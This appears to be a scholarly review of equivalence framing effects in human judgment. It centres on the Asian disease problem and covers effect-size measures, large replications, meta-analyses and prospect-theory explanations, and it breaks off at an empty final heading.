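# Equivalence framing effects in human judgment and how well they replicate

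## What equivalence framing is and how its size is measured

An equivalence framing effect occurs when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. Suppose some managers hear that a project has a 70% chance of success and others hear that it has a 30% chance of failure. The odds are the same, so if the first group funds the project more often, the wording seems to be the cause. Kühberger (2023) uses this example in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* and thinks the difference would be hard to defend rationally. The best-known case is the disease problem, a choice between two programs for 600 people at risk, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Hundreds of papers on framing have followed it.

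The principle at stake is description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman stated it in their 1986 report *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "the preference between options should be independent of their description." They counted two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as the same. The choices should then match even if the person never reflects. They thought description invariance was the one principle behind the standard theory of rational choice that nobody had rejected. Theorists usually assume it without stating it.

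Breaking the principle can leave people with less money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to consider together. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular picks amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular picks amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so each outcome is $10 better. Yet 73% of people chose the worse pair and only 3% chose the better one. When people saw the combined gambles side by side, they always took the better one.

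Most framing experiments have no objectively worse option. A person who reads one version of the disease problem can pick either program without making a visible mistake. An inconsistency appears only when researchers compare choices across wordings, so the result depends heavily on how they make that comparison.

### Same facts or different facts

In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist Druckman (2001) distinguished two things that researchers call "framing". In equivalence framing (he writes "equivalency"), the two wordings are logically interchangeable, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment, or 97% fat-free and 3% fat. In emphasis framing, the speaker picks out different considerations. For example, people tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear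 that it raises taxes. Description invariance does not apply to this case, because those are two different facts about the policy and a sensible person could let either one count. Emphasis framing is also studied more often. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% dealt with emphasis and about 20% with equivalence.

The border between equivalence and emphasis framing is not always sharp. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman would count such pairs as equivalence framing if someone can show that the two questions mean the same thing. He is stricter about question order. In one survey, 36% of respondents would let Communist reporters into the United States, but 73% would do so if they had first answered whether a Communist country should let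 American reporters in. Although the question about Communist reporters was worded identically, Druckman puts the result nearer to emphasis framing because the earlier question introduces a new consideration, even-handedness.

In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) see framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. If they are right about a particular pair of wordings, the two were never equivalent for the listener, and people broke no rule by answering them differently. Whether a pair communicates different information has to be argued case by case.

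### Risks, attributes and goals

Equivalence framing experiments differ in what they ask people to do. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that the literature looked inconsistent because researchers were studying different processes under one name. They divided the experiments into three types.

In risky-choice framing, which includes the disease problem, people choose between a certain option and a gamble. The outcomes are worded either as gains or as losses, and the wording affects willingness to take the risk. Attribute framing describes a single property in positive or negative terms, such as ground beef being 75% lean or 25% fat, and affects how people evaluate the thing described. Goal framing, also called message framing, promotes an action by describing either the benefits of taking it or the disadvantages of not taking it, and affects how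 persuasive the message is. For example, women might read in a leaflet that breast self-examination raises the chance of finding a treatable tumor, or that skipping it lowers that chance.

The types also produce different kinds of data, so comparing them requires a common unit. A risky-choice experiment usually yields the percentage of people who picked each option. An attribute experiment tends to yield ratings on a scale, and a message experiment may yield attitudes, intentions or later behavior.

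### From percentages to effect sizes

The experimenter usually assigns each participant at random to see only one of the two wordings. This makes the two groups alike on average except for the wording, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is an effect of the wording. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), who noted that most earlier framing studies used this design, instead gave 102 people both wordings, a week apart.

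For choices, the simplest measure is the framing gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of people choosing the same option under the two wordings. In Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, 28% chose the risky program in the gain frame and 78% in the loss frame, a gap of 50 points.

Percentage points are easy to read, but they treat all parts of the scale alike. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 45% to 55% are both ten points, although the first triples the number of people who choose an option and the second increases it by less than a quarter. The odds ratio distinguishes these cases. The odds of an option are the share of people who choose it divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds under one wording divided by the odds under the other. It is about 3.4 for the first rise and about 1.5 for the second. For the disease problem, the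 odds are 78/22 in the loss frame and 28/72 in the gain frame, so the ratio is about 9.1.

Cohen's h makes a similar adjustment by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. For two shares p₁ and p₂ it is

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂),

which comes to 1.05 for 78% and 28%. Kühberger notes that h is close in size to Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of their standard deviation. The measure d suits ratings best, but it can serve for choices too. Score the risky option as 1 and the sure option as 0. The standard deviation within the two groups is then about 0.43, and d is 0.50/0.43, or 1.16. Another route starts from the odds ratio and supposes that each choice reflects an underlying leaning that follows a logistic curve. The standard deviation of that curve is π/√3, about 1.81, so d is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio divided by 1.81. That gives 1.22. The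 routes do not agree exactly, and small differences between published values of d for choice tasks may mean nothing.

Going the other way, from d back to percentages, takes an extra step. With two groups of equal size, the correlation between wording and answer is

r = d / √(d² + 4).

Drawing on several large sources, Kühberger estimates the effect in the disease problem at about d = 0.60. This converts to r = 0.287, which he reports as 0.28. He then uses the binomial effect size display, which places the two groups half of r below and half of r above 50%, giving 36% and 64%. These percentages illustrate the correlation and need not match the results of any experiment.

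| Measure | 28% against 78% | 36% against 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Framing gap | 50 points | 28 points |
| Odds ratio | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Cohen's h | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Correlation r | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Cohen's d | about 1.2 | about 0.6 |

The gap between wordings can be large even if the majority chooses the same option under both. Kühberger imagines an experiment with 30 people per wording, in which 10 choose the sure option in the gain frame and 3 choose it in the loss frame. The difference is statistically significant (p = .029), so the wording had an effect. But two thirds of the gain group took the gamble, whereas in the classic pattern most people in that group choose the sure option. The result counts as a success if the framing effect is defined as a shift between wordings, but as half a failure if it is defined as caution about gains together with risk-taking about losses. A report that an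 effect "replicated" should therefore state which definition it uses.

### How many people the wording moves

It is tempting to read a 50-point gap as "the wording changed half of the people's minds." That is only the minimum. Each person in the disease problem has an answer they would give in the gain frame and an answer they would give in the loss frame, and the experiment reveals only one of them. So there are four kinds of people, and the data fix only the totals at the edges of this table:

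| | Sure option in loss frame | Risky option in loss frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure option in gain frame** | always sure | follows the wording | 72% |
| **Risky option in gain frame** | goes against the wording | always risky | 28% |
| **Total** | 22% | 78% | 100% |

Let t be the percentage who would always take the risk. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

- goes against the wording: 28 − t
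- follows the wording: 78 − t
- always sure: t − 6

If t percent of people always gamble, then choice depends on the wording for 106 − 2t percent, counting both those who follow the wording and those who go against it. No share can be negative, so t lies between 6 and 28. At t = 28, nobody goes against the wording, and choice depends on it for 50% of people. At t = 6, nobody always plays safe, 72% follow the wording and 22% go against it, so choice depends on it for 94%.

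The method comes from the analysis of medical trials, where the same problem arises when a treatment helps some patients and hurts others. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, show that adding participants would not solve this problem, because even an infinitely large experiment reveals only the totals. They also show that if the shares in both groups lie between 5% and 95%, the only 95% prediction interval guaranteed to be valid for an individual's effect includes all three possibilities: pushed one way, pushed the other way, or not moved at all.

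Estimating the share of people affected by a frame as a single number requires an assumption. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, examine one they call frame monotonicity, which is that a frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Nobody then goes against the wording, so the gap equals the share affected. In the disease problem, 50% would follow the wording, 28% would always gamble and 22% would always play safe. This seems a reasonable first guess, and it is much easier to believe than the 94% case, which requires more than a fifth of people to go against the wording. But it is probably not exactly true, because someone who is nearly indifferent may answer differently from one day to the next, whatever the wording. If the two answers were statistically independent across people, about 62% of people would give different answers in the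 two frames, and about 6% of people would do so against the wording.

Kühberger makes a small mistake here. He rounds the original result to 75% choosing as predicted under each wording and says that these participants showed the effect while the other 25% did not. But some of the people who chose the sure program in the gain frame would also have chosen it in the loss frame. Based on the exact figures, the wording could have changed the choices of anywhere from 50% to 72% of participants in the predicted direction.

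### Averages and repeats

A single experiment can give a misleading result by chance, so researchers combine many of them in a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes and usually gives larger studies more weight. The average can still be wrong if the included studies are unrepresentative. Publication bias causes this problem when results that miss the conventional threshold of significance, p < .05, go unpublished. Suppose the true gap is 10 points and each study has 30 people per wording. Near the middle of the scale, such a study reaches significance only if the observed gap is roughly 25 points or more. If journals publish only those studies, the published average will be more than double the true gap, and a meta-analysis will produce the same inflated estimate with a narrow margin of error.

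Statistical corrections for publication bias exist, but Kühberger reports continuing debate about their strengths and weaknesses. A more dependable remedy is to have many laboratories run the same experiment and pool every result, significant or not. Researchers must still choose which task to run, and Kühberger warns that risky-choice framing has no single true effect size because the tasks and their contexts differ.

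A direct replication repeats an experiment with new people, keeping the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different scenario, measure or population. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) did both, first repeating an earlier framing experiment precisely and then extending it. If a direct replication with enough participants finds no effect, the original result is in doubt. A conceptual replication that finds no effect is harder to interpret, because the idea may be wrong or the new scenario may have been a poor test of it.

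## The disease problem and its replications

In the disease problem, people imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. They choose between two programs to fight it, assuming that the scientific estimates of the consequences are exact. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman gave the gain version to 152 people and the loss version to 155.

| | Certain program | Risky program |
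|---|---|---|
| **Gain frame** | A: "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | B: 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will (28%) |
| **Loss frame** | C: "400 people will die" (22%) | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will (78%) |

A and C are the same program, since 400 of the 600 people die if only 200 live. B and D are the same gamble. All four leave 200 survivors on average, so a person could reasonably choose either the certain program or the gamble, but switching between them because the wording changed violates description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, in which each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. This makes saving 200 people for certain look better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths look worse than a two-in-three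 chance of 600 deaths.

With 307 participants, the 50-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about ten points. If those participants were typical, large replications should find gaps of roughly 40 to 60 points, but they have found smaller ones.

### One task in 36 samples

The most useful replication for judging the size of the effect is a project usually called Many Labs 1. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 published effects, including this one, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Twenty-five samples were American and 11 were from other countries. Participants did the tasks on a computer, in a laboratory for 27 samples and online for nine. The tasks came in random order, and whether the disease problem came early or late made no difference. In the disease problem, the researchers named the participants' own country instead of the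 United States and dropped the word "Asian". They fixed their main analyses in advance and counted every site's result, so publication bias could not inflate the average.

The pooled effect was d = 0.60, about half the original 1.2. An online replication atlas lists the underlying test result (χ² = 516.41) in its entry for *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. This result implies a framing gap of a little under 29 percentage points if choices were centered near 50%.

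Results for the disease problem varied across sites about as much as chance would produce, whereas results for a few other tasks, such as the question about allowing or forbidding speeches, varied well beyond chance. The sites had 176 people on average, and in samples of that size d will usually fall between 0.3 and 0.9 even if the true value is 0.60 everywhere. A site with 80 people, the minimum the organizers asked for, would miss statistical significance about one time in four. So a single small study that finds no effect is weak evidence against the effect.

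They also compared how much effect sizes varied by task and by sample. The intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a group are, was .75 when they grouped results by task and .005 when they grouped them by sample. Knowing which laboratory ran an experiment therefore barely helped predict its result. This is a reason to doubt anyone who explains a failed replication by saying that the participants or the setting must have been different. However, most of the samples came from rich Western countries, so the project is weaker evidence about people elsewhere.

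### A survey of 47 countries

The largest sample comes from COVIDiSTRESS, a survey that about 150 researchers spread through social media between March 30 and May 30, 2020. Participants answered the disease problem, again about their own country, in one of 47 languages and dialects. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analyzed the answers of 88,181 adults from 47 countries. They found that the odds of choosing the certain program were about 3.5 times as high in the gain frame as in the loss frame, and converted this odds ratio to d = 0.69.

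Im and Chen (2022) also analyzed this survey. According to Kühberger, they used over 100,000 people from 49 countries and found h = 0.612, with a 95% interval from 0.568 to 0.656. Most of the people must be the same in both papers, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Their results are also closer than they look. If 65% of people choose the certain program in the gain frame and 35% in the loss frame, Cohen's h is 0.61, while converting the odds ratio to d gives 0.68. Both papers are consistent with a gap of about 30 percentage points, almost exactly what Many Labs 1 found.

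Rachev and colleagues predicted that the stress of the pandemic would make people more susceptible to framing, and they concluded that it had because their effect size was 0.69, compared with 0.60 in Many Labs 1. Part of this difference is probably an artifact of how the effect sizes were calculated. The 0.60 matches the result of converting the chi-square statistic through a correlation, whereas converting through the odds ratio would give about 0.65 for the same data. The remaining difference of 0.04 would hardly be worth explaining. Among Americans alone the difference was larger, 0.75 against 0.63, but this comparison relies on 1,652 people who answered an invitation on social media.

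Comparing people within the survey tests the prediction better, and more stressed respondents showed only a slightly larger framing effect. The log odds ratio averaged 1.24 and rose by about 0.03 for each standard deviation of additional stress. Worry about the coronavirus had a similarly small association with the effect, and the researchers detected no association with trust in the government's response.

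Unlike Many Labs 1, the survey found differences between countries. Many Labs 1 may have missed moderate differences because it had only 11 samples from outside the United States, whereas the survey had tens of thousands of participants. But the differences are hard to interpret because national samples ranged from 97 people in Russia to 18,444 in Finland, none was designed to be representative, and 73% of the participants overall were women. Translations of "saved" may also sound more or less hopeful than the English word. The size of the effect was not clearly related to a country's income or its number of COVID-19 deaths.

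### People who have seen the problem before

The disease problem now appears in popular books, and some online research participants have seen it several times. If they recognize the trick, the effect may shrink. Two papers tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where many psychologists recruit participants.

Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Online panels in social science research*, compared Mechanical Turk workers with members of Prime Panels, a service that draws on commercial market-research panels. They first gave a short vocabulary test to catch people who were inattentive or did not understand English well. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, ran two experiments with 758 and 302 workers. Workers in the "standard" samples met the usual requirements of at least 100 completed jobs and a 95%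 approval rating, the "open" sample had no requirements, and workers in the "inexperienced" samples had completed fewer than 50 jobs.

| Sample | Had seen the problem | Certain program, gain frame | Certain program, loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler and colleagues: Mechanical Turk | 25.3% | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7 |
| Prime Panels, passed vocabulary test | 6.9% | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6 |
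| Prime Panels, failed vocabulary test | 21.0% | 65.1% | 42.6% | 22.5 |
| Robinson and colleagues, study 1: standard | 32.3% | 77.2% | 48.1% | 29.1 |
| Study 1: open | 29.6% | 71.2% | 45.0% | 26.2 |
| Study 1: inexperienced | 2.3% | 60.9% | 29.5% | 31.4 |
| Study 2: standard | 45.0% | 76.3% | 44.0% | 32.3 |
| Study 2: inexperienced | 2.0% | 64.0% | 27.6% | 36.4 |

The gap appeared in all eight samples, even among people who failed the vocabulary test. It was slightly larger among inexperienced workers than standard workers, but chance could easily explain the differences. In Chandler and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 32.8 points after excluding Mechanical Turk participants who remembered the problem, almost the same as before.

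In the COVIDiSTRESS survey, by contrast, the effect was smaller among the 6,946 participants who recognized the problem than among the 69,370 who did not. The difference was 0.28 in the log odds ratio, or roughly 0.15 in d. However, only about 110 of the Mechanical Turk workers in Chandler's experiment had seen the problem, so the experiment's estimate of the influence of familiarity was very imprecise. Its 95% interval easily includes a reduction as large as the one Rachev and colleagues found in the survey. Familiarity most likely weakens the effect somewhat but leaves most of it in place, perhaps because many people who remember the disease story have forgotten, or never learned, what the experiment was about.

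In both of Robinson and colleagues' experiments, standard Mechanical Turk workers chose the certain program more often than inexperienced workers under both wordings, by 12 to 19 percentage points. The gap between the two wordings was therefore about the same in both groups, but only a slight majority of standard workers gambled in the loss frame. The figures were 52% and 56%, compared with 78% in 1981, and neither majority was statistically significant. Wording still changed standard workers' choices a great deal, but those choices barely fit the classic pattern of caution about gains and risk-taking about losses.

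### Pandemic versions and one that nearly failed

The weakest result comes from *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025). Gaines thought the original choice must have felt remote to people in 1981, and that the pandemic offered a chance to test a choice that was familiar and serious. In September and October 2020, he put a new version to 1,000 Americans in a large election survey. They imagined being in charge of pandemic policy for their state, where lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths per week. They chose between two ways of loosening the rules, with the same numbers and probabilities as in the original problem. One group read the outcomes as lives saved, one as deaths, and one as both.

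The share choosing the certain option was only about five points higher in the gain frame than in the loss frame (p = .23). These figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 13 points, which is far below the 29 points of Many Labs 1, so lack of data does not explain the small gap. Gaines reports a Bayes factor of 0.33, which means the data were about three times as likely if the two frames had the same effect as under the alternative he tested. This is modest evidence that wording had no effect.

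One explanation is that people think harder about a choice that matters to them and are less influenced by its wording. Gaines tested this by comparing respondents with different experiences of the pandemic, and his results, if anything, point the other way. The gap was about 20 points (66% against 46%) among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, and about six points among the 353 who knew no one. It was about 14 points among people who were losing sleep over the pandemic and −3 among those who were not. These groups were small once divided among three wordings, and the larger gaps were not statistically significant. Even so, the results make it difficult to argue that a serious choice protects people from framing.

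The new text may also explain the different results. The original gain frame says that program A saves 200 people and doesn't mention the other 400. Gaines wrote that the first option would save "200 of those 600 people", which makes the remaining 400 easier to notice. He doubts that this was the main cause, because the answers departed most from the 1981 results in the loss frame, where he had not made that change. This is a fair point, but the loss frame was new in other ways. Both options were now part of a live political dispute about reopening the economy, and people's opinions about that dispute may have weakened the effect of the wording. Researchers would have to change these features one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

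Gaines's result is unusual even among experiments from the same year. He collected 11 other estimates from six articles that replicated the disease problem during 2020. None was as large as the original effect, but most were at least as large as the one in Many Labs 1. Some researchers used the 1981 text and others rewrote it to be about COVID-19, but the choice of text made little visible difference. The effects may have been larger early in the year than later, but Wolaver and Doces (2021), the only researchers to collect data at two well-separated times, found about the same effect at both.

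The replication atlas lists four replications of the 1981 paper and counts all four as successes, but only two are clearly tests of the disease problem. One is Otterbring and colleagues (2021), who also ran the problem during the pandemic and found the effect with both a real and a hypothetical disease. The other is Many Labs 1. A third replication tested a different problem from the same paper, about a shopping trip, and the atlas describes the fourth as finding that people value information more once they own it. The atlas does not include Gaines's study.

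### Changing the numbers and the subject

Almost all of these experiments used 600 lives and probabilities of one third and two thirds. Recruiting more people for the same problem gives a more precise estimate of the effect, but it cannot show whether the effect depends on those numbers.

DeKay and colleagues (2022) tackled this with a metastudy, a large experiment made up of many small ones, each with its own combination of features. As Kühberger describes it, they varied the following:

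- what was at stake: human lives, animals, crops or money
- the amount, from a tenth of a standard value to ten times that value (the standard for human lives was 600)
- the probability, with 13 different values, written as a fraction, a percentage or in words
- whether the two options had the same expected value
- whether the safer option was certain or only less risky
- the order of the options and their layout on the page

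The framing effect appeared under almost all of these changes and averaged about 26 points. This is close to the 29 points from Many Labs 1, so the effect does not seem to depend on the threat being a disease or on the number of people at risk being 600.

The metastudy also makes the near-failure of Gaines's version more puzzling, because the effect persisted in problems about money and crops, which are much further from the original than his pandemic was. But DeKay and colleagues varied features that are easy to list and combine in a short problem with exact numbers. As far as Kühberger's account shows, they did not add a political controversy or tell people they were in charge of their state.

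### The jacket and the calculator

The shopping problem, usually called the jacket-and-calculator problem, comes from the same 1981 paper. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, one for $15 and the other for $125. A branch of the store 20 minutes away was selling one of them for $5 less. When the discount was on the $15 item, 68% of 93 people said they would make the trip, compared with 29% of 88 people when it was on the $125 item.

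*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,228 people. It changed the items to a ceramic vase and a wall hanging, and one of the original researchers advised on new prices. This time, 49% said they would travel for the discount on the cheap item and 32% for the discount on the expensive one, a gap of 17 points compared with 39 in the original. The replication's effect size was d = 0.40, and its odds ratio was 2.06, down from 4.96.

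That is a large drop, but most of the effects in the project did worse. Klein and colleagues tried to replicate 28 published findings and got a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 15. The median effect size fell from d = 0.60 in the original experiments to 0.15 in the replications.

The two versions of the shopping problem are equivalent in a looser sense than the two versions of the disease problem. Programs A and C in the disease problem describe the same outcome, because anyone who knows that exactly 200 of 600 people survive can work out that 400 die. In one version of the shopping problem, a store cuts a $15 price to $10, and in the other it cuts a $125 price to $120. These are different events, so a person who read one description could not deduce the other.

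In both versions, the shopper's total bill drops from $140 to $135 in exchange for 20 minutes of travel, so the versions are equivalent if only the total money and the time matter. Most economists would probably say that nothing else should matter, but this is a view about what shoppers ought to care about, and arithmetic alone does not establish it. A shopper might think that a store that cuts a price by a third is more likely to have other bargains than a store that cuts one by 4%. That might be a poor reason to drive for 20 minutes, but acting on it is not contradictory. The experiment is good evidence that people judge a saving relative to a price, and weaker evidence that they violate description invariance.

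### What the meta-analyses average

Kühberger wrote or co-wrote three meta-analyses of framing experiments, and their results seem to disagree. The first, from 1998, covered over 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. In 1999, he and his colleagues analyzed over 40 studies that used problems similar to the disease problem. On average, 63% of people chose the certain option in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame, a gap of 22 points. In 2018, Steiger and Kühberger reanalyzed the studies from the 1998 meta-analysis, corrected for publication bias, and estimated an effect of d = 0.52.

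Much of the disagreement between the averages comes from which tasks they include. The 1998 collection mixed many kinds of framing task, including some in which wording has little influence. The 1999 analysis kept to problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, and its 22-point gap corresponds to a d between 0.44 and 0.49, depending on the conversion method. So narrowing the range of tasks is enough to raise the estimate from 0.31 to nearly 0.5, without any correction for publication bias.

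The correction in the 2018 analysis is harder to interpret. Publication bias inflates published averages, so a correction would be expected to lower them, but this one raised the average from 0.31 to 0.52. Because of how the correction was made, the increase does not support Kühberger's conclusion that "Upward correction implies no publication bias in framing research."

Steiger and Kühberger used p-curve, a method that estimates the effect size from how far significant p-values fall below .05. Missing nonsignificant studies don't affect the estimate, because the method uses only significant results. But the estimate therefore describes only the kind of study that reaches significance. This makes no difference if all studies have the same true effect, but if some tasks have larger effects than others, the significant results will come mostly from those tasks, and p-curve will give an estimate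 above the average for all tasks.

P-curve can raise the estimated effect even when a literature has serious publication bias. Suppose researchers run 200 studies with 50 people per wording. The true effect is d = 0.60 in half of them and zero in the other half, so the true average is 0.30. If half of the nonsignificant results go unpublished, the average of the published studies rises to about 0.40, a third above the true average. But nearly all the significant results come from the tasks with a real effect, so p-curve raises the estimate further, to nearly 0.60.

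Framing experiments probably resemble this example in that their effects vary. Steiger and Kühberger found estimates from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91, depending on how the task was designed. Near the middle of the scale, these correspond to gaps of about eight and 41 points. With such a mixture of effects, one would expect p-curve to correct the estimate upward whether or not some studies are missing.

Many Labs 1 provides better evidence for Kühberger's conclusion, at least for the disease problem. It included every result, and its gap of 29 points is larger than the 22-point average that he and his colleagues found in published studies in 1999. If many failed studies had gone unpublished, the published gap should have been the larger one. The comparison is imperfect because the published studies varied the problem and Many Labs 1 did not. It is also of little use for judging other framing tasks,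 whose published averages have not been checked this way. Still, selective publication is unlikely to explain most of the effect in the disease problem.

Kühberger's overall estimate of about 0.60 also draws on a small meta-analysis of experiments published in 2016, which gave d = 0.56. The estimate seems right for the standard problem, but the agreement between 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60 is partly a coincidence, because 0.52 is for a selected part of a very mixed collection and 0.60 is for a single task.

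### The direction replicates, the original size does not

If replication means that more people choose the certain program when they read about lives saved rather than deaths, the disease problem is among the most dependable results in psychology. The difference was in the expected direction in Many Labs 1, in COVIDiSTRESS as a whole, in all eight online samples and in the metastudy, and Gaines's small difference was in the same direction.

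The disease problem has a poor replication record if replication means getting the 1981 numbers again. The original gap between frames was 50 percentage points, while the online samples had gaps of 22 to 36 points and the two largest studies had gaps of about 29 and 30. Many Labs 1 found a d of 0.60 with about 6,300 people, which gives a 99% interval of 0.53 to 0.67, or roughly 44% to 56% of the original d of about 1.2. Gaines reports this interval as 53% to 67% of the original effect, probably because he read values of d as percentages of the original. Even the most favorable designs in Steiger and Kühberger's analysis had a d of 0.91, which is below the original.

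Nobody has a good explanation for why the first result was so large. Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it, since a true gap of 29 points would very rarely produce an observed gap of 50 with 307 people. Later participants' familiarity with the problem does not explain the difference, because people on Mechanical Turk who have never seen it now show gaps of about 30 to 36 points. Perhaps the participants in 1981 differed from later ones in some unmeasured way. Tversky and Kahneman may also have tried several problems and published a striking one, as most people would when introducing a new phenomenon. This would make the first published result larger than later ones without any dishonesty.

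The reversal of majorities replicates less reliably than the direction of the effect but more reliably than its size. It appears in the 1999 averages, where 63% chose the certain option for gains and 59% chose the risky option for losses. But these majorities are much smaller than the original 72% and 78%, so most people in a slightly more cautious group may not choose the risky option for losses. Only a slim majority of the experienced Mechanical Turk workers did.

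A gap of 25 to 30 points is a sensible prediction for a new experiment with the standard text, but only a starting point for a new scenario. The gap barely changed when DeKay and colleagues varied the stakes, amounts and probabilities, but most of it disappeared when Gaines kept the numbers and rewrote the story around them.

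## The disease problem with both outcomes stated

The original disease problem states only part of the certain program's outcome. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400 people, and "400 people will die" leaves out the other 200. For the risky program, each frame states both the good and bad outcomes, with their probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman treated the unstated outcomes as obvious, because 600 minus 200 is 400. The psychologist David Mandel calls this the proof-by-arithmetic argument and thinks it fails if readers do not take the numbers as exact. People often use a number as a minimum. If a landlord asks whether a tenant has $500 in the bank, a tenant with $700 can truthfully say yes. "200 people will be saved" could likewise mean that at least 200 will be saved.

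### Reading the numbers as minimums

If people read the numbers as minimums, the two frames describe different choices. "At least 200 people will be saved" means that between 200 and 600 people survive, while "at least 400 people will die" means that between 0 and 200 do. The gamble leaves 200 survivors on average in both frames. So a person who wants the most survivors has a reason to choose the certain program in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, which is the usual pattern. Researchers call this explanation the lower-bounding hypothesis.

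In 2014, Mandel tested whether people read the numbers this way. He gave participants a similar problem about 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, then asked whether they had taken the number to mean "at least", "exactly" or "at most". When the problem stated only one of the two outcomes, 64% answered "at least" and 30% answered "exactly". Because participants answered this question after making their choice, some may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that nearly everyone does the subtraction.

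In another experiment, Mandel added "exactly" to the original text. With the usual wording, 58% chose the certain program in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But each version had only about 38 people, so the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points. The true effect with "exactly" could be zero or as large as the effect found with the usual wording. The reduction in the gap was not statistically significant (p = .293).

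Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated this experiment with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" (p < .001). Mandel had put more weight on a rating of how strongly people preferred each program, and his result for that measure did not replicate either. Simmons and Nelson also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs the problem with "exactly" in his class every year. Over two years, 63% of his students chose the certain program in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. Mandel welcomed the replication but, in a longer reply, disputed what it showed.

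These results make it unlikely that minimum readings explain the whole effect, but such readings may still contribute to it, since many people report them. Adding "exactly" to "200 people will be saved" removes the ambiguity, but the reader still has to work out that 400 people will die.

### Prospect theory and its gambles

Prospect theory explains the framing effect without any misreading. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that the wording sets this point. A person who reads about lives saved starts from 600 deaths and counts each survivor as a gain. A person who reads about deaths starts from zero deaths and counts each one as a loss. In the version of the theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the value of a gain of x is x^0.88, and the value of a loss of the same size is −2.25 × x^0.88. Kühberger gives these estimates in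 his review. Applied to the disease problem, with each outcome multiplied by its probability, they give the following values:

| | Certain program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain frame** | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 |
| **Loss frame** | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −417.7 |

The certain program has the higher value in the gain frame and the lower value in the loss frame, so the theory predicts the switch, which comes from the exponent. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. It multiplies both options in the loss frame equally, so it does not affect which one is preferred, although people often cite loss aversion to explain the disease problem. The full theory also gives moderate and high probabilities less weight than their stated values, which makes the two-thirds chance of 600 deaths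 look less bad and widens the difference between the programs in the loss frame.

None of these values can be converted into the percentage of people who would choose a given program. Kühberger points out that prospect theory has no model of error, so taken literally it predicts that everyone will choose the certain program for gains and the gamble for losses.

The pattern of choices behind prospect theory has held up well. Kahneman and Tversky built the theory in 1979 on 20 choices between money gambles, with at most 141 people answering each one. In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated 17 of these choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries. With the countries pooled, the results replicated for 94% of the choices and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between choices that Kahneman and Tversky used to argue for the theory. Most effects were smaller than in 1979.

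The weakest result was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses of the same amounts. It replicated in 73% of the tests across countries, whereas the other five effects that Ruggeri and colleagues examined replicated in all 19 countries. This is a problem for the explanation of the disease problem, which depends on the same switch from caution to risk-taking. One of the five effects was a form of framing, but it also concerned money. The replication is therefore good evidence that prospect theory describes choices between money gambles. It did not test whether the words "saved" and "die" change people's reference points, or how people treat an option when only half of its outcome is stated.

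DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, notes that prospect theory does not specify how to treat negations such as "400 people will not be saved" or what people infer from an incomplete description. Suppose the certain program says "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved." If the 400 count as zero gain, the calculation above does not change and the framing effect should stay the same size. If they count as 400 losses, the prediction changes.

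### Comparing words instead of numbers

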